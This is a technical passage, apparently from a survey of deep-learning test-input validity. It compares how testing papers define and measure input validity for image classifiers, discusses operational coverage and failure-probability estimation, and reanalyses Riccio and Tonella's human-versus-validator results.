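A tester can also ask whether the tests reach every part of the domain. EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this suggestion into a strict rule. They remove combinations that are impossible or not critical for safety and then require at least one test in each of the others:

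r_cov = (number of required combinations tested) / (number of required combinations) = 1.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its inputs are the relative altitude (100 intervals), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9), which give 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed and ignoring the previous advice reduced this to 192,000.

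They then used the laws of motion to remove encounters that could not become dangerous. In their scenarios, the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, the greatest altitude difference that can still lead to a near collision, in feet, is

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 3200τ/60),

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the domain and 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision. With ten seconds left, h_max is about 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet away poses no danger. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

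Earlier simulations, which nobody had designed for coverage, produced 1.97 million rows of data but reached only 2,001 of the required combinations, or 2.6%. Testers can use the list of missing combinations to create new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative, but the rule about aircraft moving apart is open to question. Suppose one aircraft is below another and descending. If the network wrongly advises the lower aircraft's pilot to climb, the advice can create a conflict. Such encounters also occur in ordinary flight, so a tester looking for harmful or unnecessary advice should keep them.

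#### Images within a single combination

In VerticalCAS, the intervals divide the numbers the network receives, but for a camera they can only divide a description of the scene. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if the tester wants each one for all 43 sign classes in the original data. Some combinations may be impossible, but the total exceeds the number of images in the collection.

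Even so, each combination contains an enormous number of images, and a single image is enough to cover it. A clean image and the same image with DLFuzz noise fall into the same combination. EASA acknowledges the problem, saying it is impossible to codify every background an image might have.

Coverage also does not require the network to give the right answer. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as necessary for safety, but it needs separate evidence of correct behaviour. A correct answer on one picture would still be weak evidence about the rest of the combination, since the network could fail on another picture with the same combination.

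### Comparing test data with field data

A tester who has a sample of inputs from actual use can run statistical tests to check whether some measurable property has the same distribution in the generated inputs. EASA mentions the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for properties such as altitude, time of day and image brightness. EASA also warns that such properties may be too shallow for images.

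Shuffling the pixels within a photograph from a car's camera turns it into static but doesn't change its average brightness or contrast. Any test that compares only these two properties will therefore find no difference between a set of photographs and their shuffled versions.

EASA also describes a more general check, a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Developers must show that the function gives high values for suitable data sets and low values for unsuitable ones. It can work on images directly, but the developers must again choose examples of unsuitable data, as with DAIV's anomaly set. A set could also get a high value even if it contains a few images that no camera would produce. In slides on MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning, EASA notes a lack of tools made for checking completeness and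 representativeness.

### Expert review

Specialists can judge whether the written conditions are right. EASA wants people who know the system and its environment to review the parameters of the domain, their ranges and the links between them. In Hawkins's example, experts also suggested combinations that had caused problems for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The developers added these to the verification data.

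An expert can notice a shadow that falls the wrong way in a generated picture, or a road sign at an impossible height. Faint noise is harder to judge because tools such as DLFuzz are designed to keep it invisible, and an expert who sees no difference from the original cannot tell whether the camera could have caused it. Answering that requires measurements of the camera's own noise. Experts may also dismiss a rare event because they have never seen it, and their estimates of how often something happens cannot replace actual counts.

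### The probability of failure in use

Coverage gives every combination equal weight, but a user meets some conditions far more often than others. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can direct effort towards improbable conditions. To predict how often a system will fail, a tester needs p_op. The probability of failure is the expected error under the operational profile:

θ = E_{x ~ p_op}[1{f(x) ≠ h(x)}],

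where 1{f(x) ≠ h(x)} is 1 if the network's answer differs from the class that people see, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs fall into separate groups, the formula becomes a weighted average,

θ = Σ wᵢ eᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of group i in use and eᵢ is the error rate within it.

Suppose a network fails on 30% of images taken in fog and 1% of those taken in clear weather. A test set with equal numbers of both has an error rate of 15.5%. If only 2% of the images in use show fog, the probability of failure is

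θ = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158,

or 1.58%, about a tenth of the rate on the test set. The same network has a different failure rate in a foggier place:

| Share of fog in use | Probability of failure | Share of failures that occur in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.58% | 38% |
| 10% | 3.90% | 77% |
| 50% | 15.50% | 97% |

The profile can also change which of two networks is better. Suppose a second network fails on 10% of foggy images and 2% of clear ones. On the evenly split test set its error rate is 6%, below the first network's 15.5%. With 2% fog its error rate is 2.16%, above the first network's 1.58%. The second network is better only when fog makes up more than about 4.8% of use.

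θ counts every failure equally. A missed stop sign in fog may do more harm than one in clear weather, because other drivers have less time to react. A tester can replace the 0 or 1 in the formula with the expected harm of each failure, but that requires an estimate of harm as well as of frequency.

Safety requirements can also depend on the profile. Hawkins's example starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. To turn this into a probability of missing any one sign, the developers need to know how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. If the limit were one missed sign, the permitted probability would be 0.5% for a car that met 200 signs and 0.25% for a car that met 400.

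### Testing with inputs sampled from use

The most direct way to estimate θ is operational testing, in which testers draw inputs at random from actual use, label them and count the failures. Stefani and colleagues contrast their approach with RELAI, an earlier software-testing method by Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo that samples inputs according to the operational profile. The sampled inputs are relevant by construction, even in their pixel-level detail, as long as they come from the same camera and processing steps that the system will use.

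Labelling is the main cost, so testers want to learn as much as possible from each image. In the fog example, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 20 with fog. The estimate of θ would typically differ from the true value by about 0.39 percentage points (its standard error). That is tolerable, but the error rate in fog would be estimated from only those 20 or so images, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

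If the tester knows the share of fog and can recognise foggy images cheaply, for example from weather records, a better method is to sample each group separately and combine the results with the weights wᵢ. To estimate θ as precisely as possible, the number of images from each group should be proportional to

wᵢ √(eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)).

Here that means about 86 foggy and 914 clear images, which lowers the standard error of θ to about 0.34 points and that of the error rate in fog to about 5 points. An even split would reduce the standard error of the error rate in fog to about 2 points but increase that of θ to 0.44 points. In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates first from a small sample.

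#### Failures found by a generator

A test input generator does not sample from p_op. If testers knew the distribution q from which it drew its inputs, they could correct for the difference by giving each result the weight p_op(x)/q(x), because

θ = E_{x ~ q}[1{f(x) ≠ h(x)} · p_op(x)/q(x)].

This requires q(x) to be positive wherever a failure could occur in use. In the evenly split test set, each foggy image has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each clear image has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. These weights bring the result back to 1.58%.

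For a generator that searches for failures, q is usually unknown, and p_op is as hard to estimate for single images as p_train. Finding 300 failures shows that the network can fail on those inputs, but not how often it will fail in use, since a faster computer might find 3,000 failures in the same network.

Operational testing also has limits. If a random sample of 1,000 images contains no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that θ is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that takes many pictures per second could still fail several times a minute. Rare dangerous conditions may not appear in the sample, which is one reason to combine operational testing with domain coverage or generated tests. Field data also describe past use, but a car sold in a new country will be driven on different roads.

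### A black frame from a failed camera

An automated car's camera can fail and deliver an entirely black image. No person can recognise a road user or a sign in it, so h(x) = none, but the deployed system may still meet this input. If a tester discards every image that people cannot recognise, the tester will not find out what the car does when its camera fails in this way.

Whether the black frame belongs to O depends on how the developers wrote the domain. ISO 34503 describes the conditions around a vehicle, and an annex adds the conditions inside it. EASA allows a network's domain to include properties of its sensors, such as camera brightness and contrast or blur from vibration. A domain that covers only the weather and the road would exclude camera failure, although p_op would still give it some probability. Developers who want to test for camera failure can include it in the domain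 or state the requirement separately.

A black frame has no correct class. In the formula for θ, f(x) is always a class but h(x) is "none" for this frame, so any answer the network gives counts as a failure, and better training cannot change that. The system needs another output, like the error behaviour e in an ordinary program, and the test should check whether the system rejects the image.

In Hawkins's example, a processing step before the network can reject images that are too dark or noisy or that show signs of camera damage, such as dead pixels. A rejection can trigger a mechanism that puts the whole vehicle into a safe state. Hawkins assumes that other safety work deals with errors caused by random hardware failures, so fully testing a broken camera may be the job of the vehicle's developers rather than the network's testers.

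A tester can measure how often such a step accepts unusable images and how often it rejects usable ones. A stricter brightness limit lowers the first rate but may raise the second. On an unlit road at night, a strict limit could reject images in which the network would have found a sign. The developers therefore need test images from a failing camera and from the darkest conditions within the domain.

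A validator trained for distributional validity may not catch images that lack contrast, because density models can give single-colour images very high scores. A direct check for contrast would be simpler and more reliable for this fault.

Partial failures are harder to classify. Riccio and Tonella suggest that pixel-level changes like those DeepXplore and DLFuzz make are rare outside attacks, except when a camera malfunctions. A few dead pixels may leave a stop sign readable. The picture then still has a correct class, and developers have to decide whether the car should keep driving with a slightly damaged camera. If they decide it should, the picture is an ordinary test of the classifier.

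A camera can also fail without producing an odd picture. If it freezes, it may keep delivering the same clear image of an empty road. That image is likely under the training data, and people recognise it easily, but the road has changed since the camera took it. No check on the pixels of a single image can detect this, so the system has to compare successive frames, check their time stamps or use another sensor.

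## How testing papers merged the four properties

A frozen camera's picture of an empty road is likely under the training data and easy to recognise, but it no longer shows what is in front of the car. Checking one property doesn't establish the others, yet many testing papers define a valid input by one property, measure a second and draw conclusions about a third. Researchers have done this in three ways. Some assume an input is fair because the change to its seed was small. Some measure a proxy and treat it as the property. Others test how likely an input is and draw conclusions about what will happen in use.

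### Assuming the property because the change was small

In 2017, Pei and colleagues wanted their tool, DeepXplore, to generate images that a camera could physically produce, a requirement close to operational relevance. They limited the tool to a few kinds of change, such as altered brightness or a covered rectangle, and assumed the results would be realistic, but did not compare them with a camera's output.

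DeepXplore's way of finding errors depends on a different property, semantic validity. If two networks assign different classes to an image that has one correct class, at least one of them is wrong, even if the correct class is no longer the seed's. But a digit that DeepXplore has brightened until it is almost white has no correct class, so a disagreement about it doesn't show that either network is wrong.

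DeepRoad, a 2018 tool for testing driving networks, used a generative adversarial network to turn ordinary road scenes into rainy and snowy ones. Its designers expected a network to steer in much the same way in both versions, so they assumed label preservation. They used the term "input validation" for a separate check, which measured how far an image was from the training images, using features from an existing image network. A snowy scene could be suitable for the steering test but fail this check if the training images showed only dry roads.

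Assuming that a change preserves the label is riskier when several changes occur together. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, describe a framework for testing classifiers under combinations of changes such as blur, contrast and zoom. Each change has a severity from 0 to 5, and a list σ gives the severities for one test. The robustness score is

r_σ = (1/n) Σ 1{f(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ},

where π_σ applies the changes to the image xᵢ, yᵢ is the original label and n is the number of images. Arif and colleagues expect the changes to preserve the label. But a person who can read a blurred digit, or a faint one, may not be able to read a digit that is both.

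In one illustration by Arif and colleagues, three changes give separate scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the changes act independently, the score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or 496 failures in 1,000 images. If people could recognise nothing in 200 of those 496 images, the network would be wrong on 296 of the 800 recognisable images, an error rate of 37% instead of 49.6%. Arif and colleagues leave the choice of changes to experts in the field and state that their framework does not assess semantic validity.

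*FuzzInsight* drops the usual limits on pixel distance because they can exclude fog, rain and changes of light that affect a whole picture. It describes its changes as realistic and "from the operational domain", and counts an altered image as a failure if the network no longer gives the seed's label. This assumes that the changes preserve the label because they are realistic, rather than because they are small. But real fog can hide a traffic sign completely, so a realistic change may still make the label wrong. Driving conditions are also more relevant to the German traffic signs in one of the paper's four data sets than to the handwritten digits in another. The researchers claim only that the changes are intended to approximate such conditions, and they published a validity assessment with a sample of their generated images.

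### Three meanings of V

Dola and colleagues give their definition in enough detail for a reader to follow each step from specification to measurement. They use the letter V for three different things.

The paper first uses V for the set of inputs to which the specification S assigns a proper output instead of an error. Its accuracy requirement is that a network N agrees with S on inputs from V with probability at least 1 − ε, and there it calls V "the valid input distribution". When it introduces its generative model, it calls V "the training distribution".

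#### From a set to a distribution

The probability of a correct answer depends on how often each input occurs, but a set specifies only which inputs belong to it. Suppose a specification admits every handwritten digit, including sevens with a bar through the stem, and a network misreads every barred seven but nothing else. With ε = 1%, the network meets the requirement in a country where barred sevens make up 0.5% of the digits but fails it in one where they make up 5%, even though the set V and the network are the same in both.

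This step also weakens the requirement. An ordinary program breaks its specification if it gives one wrong output for an input in V, but the network in the first country can misread every barred seven and still meet its requirement.

#### From the intended distribution to the training distribution

Treating the training distribution as the intended distribution assumes that developers collected examples representative of the inputs the network should handle. Dola and colleagues state this assumption in their introduction, describing the training examples as representative of the distribution of valid inputs.

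If the developers collected all their digits in the first country, barred sevens are rare in the training data. A validator that rejects the least likely 1% of training images could then reject every barred seven as invalid, including those that reveal failures, even though the specification admits them. A validator could also accept inputs that the specification excludes, such as the German traffic signs that Hawkins's developers had to remove from the data for a British system.

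#### From the training distribution to a score

The experiments use DAIV's score and a threshold in place of the training distribution. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the validity of their own generator's tests relative to the autoencoder. They also checked their results with PixelCNN++ and called for further studies with other detectors.

The paper's conclusion describes invalid inputs as lying "off the training distribution as judged by state-of-the-art techniques", which matches what the experiments measured. The paper also suggests that developers might reject many of these tests while sorting failures, but the experiments included no human assessors to check this prediction. It may be right for some generators, but a low reconstruction probability cannot establish it, since people can easily read some of the images that DAIV rejects.

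### Treating a proxy as the property

In their 2024 paper *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues explain "invalid" as "out of the learned distribution", but they asked people to judge which images really were invalid. Four volunteers assessed images that several generators made from 100 seeds per data set, and a third person decided when two assessors disagreed.

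For MNIST, the volunteers chose a digit or said that the image did not show one, which tests semantic validity. For photographs from the Udacity driving data set, they said whether a camera was likely to capture such a scene in real driving. The questionnaire's example was whether a person could see the road clearly and steer with confidence, which combines operational relevance with human ability. A car's camera can capture fog too thick for anyone to steer in, so two careful assessors could answer differently about the same foggy picture.

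The human answers show that the explanation of "invalid" as "outside the learned distribution" cannot be taken literally. The volunteers accepted 92% of the MNIST images made by DLFuzz, while PixelCNN++ classified all of them as invalid. Under that explanation, either PixelCNN++ had learned the distribution badly or people found nearly all of the invalid images valid.

Zhang and colleagues then added distribution scores to the objectives of existing generators and reported 2% to 10% more valid inputs by human assessment. This range combines results for two properties. On MNIST, the share of images that people accepted rose by 2 or 3 percentage points for three generators and did not change for the fourth. With 100 seeds, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The 10-point increase, from 75% to 85%, came from driving photographs with altered brightness, which people had judged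 using the question about real driving. The other three driving generators could not improve because people had already accepted all their images.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues' evaluation is stronger than that of Dola and colleagues, who used the same autoencoder to guide their search and to judge its results. Zhang and colleagues merge the properties more in their wording than in their experiment, where they treat the human answers as the truth and compare the automated scores with them.

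#### A worse score for a clearer image

Arif and colleagues call their measures of input quality proxies for validity. For images, they use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares two collections of images using features from an existing image network. A low KID means the altered images resemble the originals as a group. They calculated it for all 1,296 combinations of four changes, each at six severities.

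KID sometimes agreed with the researchers' visual judgments. On one benchmark, they judged that images with a KID of up to about 0.06 were generally valid. Two altered versions of the same picture both had a total severity of 10, but the version with a KID of 0.043 was probably valid and the one with 0.088 probably was not. KID was therefore more informative than total severity for this pair.

On another benchmark, people could identify only some of the images that had the same KID score. Near the boundary of validity, some images with worse scores were easier to identify than others with better scores, so a threshold between those scores would discard the clearer images and keep the less identifiable ones.

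One possible reason is that each KID score applies to a combination of severities, not to a single image. The same blur may erase a small, faint object but leave a large one easy to see, and both images get the same score. The features KID uses may also change a lot when an image is altered in a way that hardly affects recognition. Arif and colleagues conclude that plausibility depends on the data set, the changes and the application.

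For text, they use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an altered text with that of the original. Its purpose is therefore closer to label preservation than that of KID, which compares distributions. But a high BERTScore can be misleading. Inserting "not" after "would" in a film review that ends "I would see it again" changes praise to criticism, yet the two versions could still get a high score because they share nearly all their words.

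Arif and colleagues let users exclude tests whose predicted KID exceeds a threshold, and they attribute failures on those tests to invalid inputs. A user who applies such a threshold without looking at the images is treating a proxy for validity as validity itself. Arif and colleagues warn against this, saying that choosing a threshold takes expertise in the field and may require manual inspection.

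### Drawing conclusions about use from likelihood

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) asked whether the errors that testing tools report are meaningful. They distinguished errors caused by a poor-quality model from errors on outliers that the model cannot handle because it lacked suitable training data. They made this distinction because deep learning gives no statistical guarantee for data outside the learned distribution.

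The distinction helps a developer decide what to fix. If the network misclassifies ordinary digits, the developer may need to change the model or its training procedure. If it misclassifies digits on grey backgrounds because the training set contained none, adding some may be enough.

However, an error can still matter to a user even when there is no guarantee. If a company's scanner produces grey backgrounds, its records will contain wrong numbers whichever explanation is correct. Low likelihood does not distinguish such errors from errors on inputs that have no correct label, such as a picture of a shirt.

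Berend and colleagues studied 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They also retrained networks on the errors they had found. Taking the data distribution into account during both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it, though this was the largest gain, not a typical one. This is good evidence that developers should consider the distribution when they choose examples for retraining, but it does not show which errors matter in use.

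#### Snow on a power line

The introduction to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of three properties. It describes valid inputs as those that fall within the expected distribution and satisfy constraints set by the training data. It then cites Riccio and Tonella's definition, which depends on human recognition, as a particular case of this description. It also says that invalid inputs produce errors that would never occur within the system's intended operational boundaries.

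Their own test also differs. A person or a trained program compares an original image with its altered version, and the pair is valid if the altered version is "a legitimate modification of the original". This is closest to label preservation, because the verdict depends on the original image, or seed.

An example from their industrial partner shows how the properties can diverge. SmartInside AI makes software that looks for faults in equipment such as power lines. To prepare for Canadian winters, it added artificial snow to a photograph taken in South Korea. Ghobari and colleagues accept one snowy version and reject two others:

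- In one, the snow is so dense that even an expert could not see a fault. Dense snow does occur in Canada, so the image may be operationally relevant even though nobody can give it a correct label.
- In the other, the snowflakes make no sense as part of the scene. An expert might still see the equipment well enough to label it, but a camera would be unlikely to produce the picture.

The accepted version could also fail a strict likelihood filter if the training images contained little snow. The company makes such pictures to test its software before using it in a place with different weather, so the filter could remove the tests the company most needs.

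Ghobari and colleagues also describe two earlier validators as measures of how well an altered image matches its original. This is true of Hu and colleagues' validator, which uses visual information fidelity. Riccio and Tonella's validator uses an autoencoder's error on the altered image and does not need the original. Ghobari and colleagues' list of 13 measures correctly describes the autoencoder as a measure of distance from the distribution of a set of original images. Calling both validators image comparisons obscures the difference between how similar two images are and how likely one image is.

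#### Rare inputs as invalid tests and as good tests

In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a departure from the expected output "under specific task specifications and operational conditions". By this definition, a wrong answer outside those conditions is not an error. The testing loop they describe uses coverage as feedback, on the assumption that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors easier to find. Coverage does not measure whether an input meets the operational conditions, so a tester has to check this separately before calling a reported failure an inference error.

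Searching for coverage can also favour inputs that a validator would reject. *FuzzInsight* describes corner cases as rare inputs in low-probability regions and considers them essential for exposing defects. One of its coverage measures rewards an altered image if the network's internal representation of it moves farther from the average for its class. Dola and colleagues, however, would discard an input if its estimated likelihood were too low.

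Both approaches are reasonable, but a tester cannot judge from likelihood alone whether a rare input is a useless test or an important one. That depends on whether the input has a correct label and whether the system will receive it.

*FuzzInsight* also retrained networks on its generated images. Accuracy on generated images held back from retraining rose by an average of about 78 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points. The held-back images were made with the same kinds of change as the retraining images and kept their seeds' labels. The gain shows that the networks learned to handle those changes, but testing them for real fog or rain would require photographs taken in such weather.

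### Papers that keep properties apart

Some papers already separate several of the properties. Riccio and Tonella distinguish whether an image is recognisable from whether it keeps its label, and the 2024 benchmark by Maryam and colleagues counts the two separately.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* defines valid inputs as "plausible and human-recognizable". It reports separately whether images pass an automated screen and whether people accept them, and it states that automated proxies cannot guarantee semantic validity. The results support this. Although the similarity thresholds were the same for every data set, reviewers accepted 22 to 25 of every 25 screened FashionMNIST images but only 13 to 17 of every 25 from CIFAR-10. The reviewers judged whether each image was "class-plausible", which could mean plausible as a member of the original class or of any class.

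*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses the label to define which features are relevant to a task. A feature is irrelevant if h(x) = h(x′) for every pair of images x and x′ that differ only in that feature, and relevant if changing it can change the label. For a network that detects glasses, eyebrows are irrelevant and the glasses are relevant.

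The testing tool Detect treats changes to irrelevant and relevant features differently. When it changes an irrelevant feature, it keeps the original label and checks whether the network's confidence drops sharply. When it changes a relevant feature, it uses a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to label the new image. If the change removes a person's glasses and the network outputs "no glasses", Detect can count that output as correct.

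The definition of an irrelevant feature covers every possible pair, but Detect can examine only a few. A vision-language model classifies several pairs for each feature, and the majority result determines whether the feature counts as irrelevant. Label preservation for all later images depends on that sample. The image generator also cannot isolate features perfectly, so changing the eyebrows might slightly alter the glasses. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues treat a feature as relevant if changing it clearly affects what the task is about. They also collected 1,069 answers from 69 people to see how well the vision-language model agreed with human judgment.

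### What each paper defines, measures and concludes

The table uses the names of the four properties where they fit. Several papers use more than one definition, so the table lists the ones that matter most for each paper's results.

| Year | Paper | Property defined | Property or proxy measured | Subject of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pei and colleagues | Operational relevance: a camera could produce the image | None directly; the tool limits the kinds of change | Errors by the network |
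| 2018 | DeepRoad | Distributional validity, for its input check | Distance from the training images in a network's features | Consistent steering and safer use |
| 2020 | Berend and colleagues | Distributional validity | Effect of taking the distribution into account in testing and retraining | Which errors are meaningful |
| 2021 | Dola and colleagues | Membership of a specified set, then distributional validity | Reconstruction probability, with a second density model as a check | Value of the tests, and whether developers would reject them |
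| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Distributional validity | Semantic validity for digits; plausibility to people for driving | Number of valid tests and reliability of validators |
| 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Operational relevance, within the definition of an error | Coverage, in the testing loop they describe | Errors by the network |
| 2025 | Ghobari and colleagues | Distributional and semantic validity, then a legitimate change to the original | Human verdicts on pairs of images | Which tests reflect real-world conditions |
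| 2026 | *Latent Regularization* | Semantic validity and plausibility | Automated screening, then human review | Failures on images that people accept |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Label preservation, feature by feature | Verdicts of a vision-language model, compared with people's | Reliance on irrelevant features |
| 2026 | Arif and colleagues | Label preservation, with plausibility as a separate concern | KID for images and BERTScore for text, both named as proxies | Robustness to combined changes |
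| 2026 | *FuzzInsight* | Operational relevance: realistic changes | Coverage, and failures judged by the seed's label | Robustness to changes in the environment |

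## Three properties measured on the same generated images

In 2022, Riccio and Tonella measured three of the four properties on the same images. They used DAIV and SelfOracle to assess whether each image was likely under the training data. People then said which class they saw in each image, if any, and their answers measure both semantic validity and label preservation. The results show how often an image has one property without another, and how much a ranking of generators depends on which property a tester counts.

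### How the experiment worked

The study compared five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws digits from curves. Each tool produced 100 images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. DeepJanus was excluded there because the researchers found no description of a photograph that it could usefully edit. All 1,080 images were reported as failures. The tools had no time limit, since the study was about validity rather than speed.

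The researchers had to change some of the tools. DeepXplore normally searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, but here it searched for images that a single network misclassified. Sinvad had a generative model only for digits, so for ImageNet they paired it with BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network that Feature Perturbations already used. They also copied each classifier's weights from one programming library to another so that every tool tested the same networks.

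Both validators were trained on the classifier's training images. The researchers followed Dola and colleagues in choosing DAIV's anomaly sets for MNIST and SVHN. For ImageNet, they chose CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Across 110 surveys, 220 people judged the images, with two people judging each image. The human results exclude images whose two judges disagreed about validity.

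The classifiers and generators are old. LeNet, the digit network, dates from 1998, and the SVHN and ImageNet networks from 2014. The generators appeared between 2017 and 2021, and none uses a diffusion model. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* tested diffusion models but left out automated validators because they check only the training distribution and ignore the label, so it doesn't show how DAIV or SelfOracle would classify images from a diffusion model. A stronger classifier might also change the results, since DeepJanus had to distort digits more to make an accurate network misclassify them than a poor one.

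The study used one seed class per task, the digit 5 for the digit images and pizza for the ImageNet images, so other classes could give different results. In the 2024 benchmark, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizza images kept their label with the larger search step, compared with 56% of its valid teddy bear images.

The ImageNet results are also based on only 20 images per generator, so a single image changes a percentage by at least five points. Maryam and colleagues later considered the 80 ImageNet images too few to train or test a validator.

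### What people saw in the images

The table groups the reported failures by what the two assessors saw. The last two columns are calculated from the study's published counts and percentages.

| Data set | Reported failures | Assessors disagreed on validity | No class recognised | Another class | Seed's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 22 | 19 | 97 | 362 |
| SVHN | 500 | 134 | 70 | 182 | 114 |
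| ImageNet | 80 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 61 |
| **Total** | **1,080** | **166** | **95** | **282** | **537** |

About half of the reported failures were true misclassifications. The share was 72% on MNIST but 23% on SVHN. SVHN images are small, blurry photographs, and the two assessors disagreed about the validity of 27% of them, compared with 4% on MNIST.

The calculation depends on the denominator of the label-preservation percentages, which Riccio and Tonella define as the number of images that both assessors recognised. The reported numbers fit this definition. For Sinvad on ImageNet, the study reports 83%, which matches 5 of the 6 images that both assessors recognised. No whole number out of the 20 generated images, or out of the 10 on which the assessors agreed, rounds to 83%. The other thirteen percentages also correspond to whole numbers of recognised images.

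If one person labels an image "5" and another labels it "6", they agree that it is valid, but the paper does not specify whether the image counts as keeping its label if the seed was a 5. The counts of true misclassifications could therefore include some images in which only one person saw the seed's class.

### Where the validators and people disagreed

The next table covers the 914 images on which the assessors agreed about validity. An ideal validator would reject all of the unrecognisable images and none of the recognisable ones.

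| Data set and generator | Recognisable images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle | Unrecognisable images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 75 | 65 | 60 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 99 | 59 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 93 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
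| SVHN, DeepXplore | 52 | 31 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 70 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 67 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 61 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 46 | 46 | 46 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
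| **Total** | **819** | **216** | **107** | **95** | **40** | **29** |

Some of these counts differ from the acceptance rates that the paper gives elsewhere. For DLFuzz on MNIST, the paper reports that SelfOracle accepted 85 of all 100 images and DAIV accepted 37, but in the counts above, SelfOracle accepted 99 and DAIV accepted 40. DAIV's figures for DeepJanus on MNIST also differ by at least one image. These discrepancies do not affect SVHN or ImageNet.

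#### Grey backgrounds and blank pictures on MNIST

DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's digits, where its verdicts matched people's on only 10 of 93 images. It rejected 65 images that people recognised and accepted all 18 that they did not.

The autoencoder rejected the 65 images because DeepXplore often left grey backgrounds, and the autoencoder was trained only on digits on black. People ignored the grey and read the digit.

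It is harder to explain why both validators accepted the 18 images, and the study does not examine this. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black. An almost black picture resembles the empty background that fills most of every training image, so an autoencoder may reproduce it easily. This explanation does not obviously apply to an almost white picture.

DLFuzz also disturbs the background, but only with faint noise. People recognised all 99 images on which they agreed. SelfOracle accepted all 99 and DAIV rejected 59, although the two autoencoders had nearly the same architecture. The way they score an image may explain the difference, though the study did not test this. DAIV's decoder predicts a variance for each pixel. Near the edge of an MNIST image, where training pixels are nearly always black, it can learn a very small variance, which makes even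 faint noise extremely improbable. SelfOracle averages the squared error over the whole image, so the same noise adds little to its score.

#### Redrawn house numbers on SVHN

The assessors agreed on 76 of DeepJanus's black-and-white drawings of house numbers and could read 46 of them. DAIV rejected all 76. SelfOracle accepted one, which was among the 30 that the assessors could not read.

The validators therefore correctly rejected nearly all the unreadable drawings, but only because they rejected nearly everything DeepJanus made from SVHN. They were trained on colour photographs, and a black-and-white drawing looks unlike those whether or not a person can read it.

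This mistake matters little to a tester who wants true misclassifications, because people saw a 5 in only 4 of the 46 readable images. Riccio and Tonella attribute the low number to the description that DeepJanus edits, which suits the clean strokes of MNIST but not photographs. With MNIST seeds, DeepJanus made 96 recognisable images, and about 89 of them still showed a 5.

#### Brightness and patches on SVHN

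SelfOracle accepted nearly all of DeepXplore's SVHN images, including all 16 that people could not recognise. DAIV rejected 10 of those 16 (63%) and 31 of the 52 recognisable images (60%), so its rejections were almost unrelated to whether people could recognise an image.

The thresholds account for much of the difference. SelfOracle's low false-alarm rate makes it very lenient. DAIV uses CIFAR-10 as its anomaly set, and about half of DeepXplore's images scored more like CIFAR-10 than like house numbers. An image with a covered patch or altered brightness may score like a CIFAR-10 photograph and still show a clear digit.

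#### Meaningless pictures on ImageNet

Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet images, including six that neither assessor could recognise. Sinvad generated four of those six. Its images were the hardest to judge. The assessors agreed on only 10 of its 20 images, and both recognised something in 6 of those 10.

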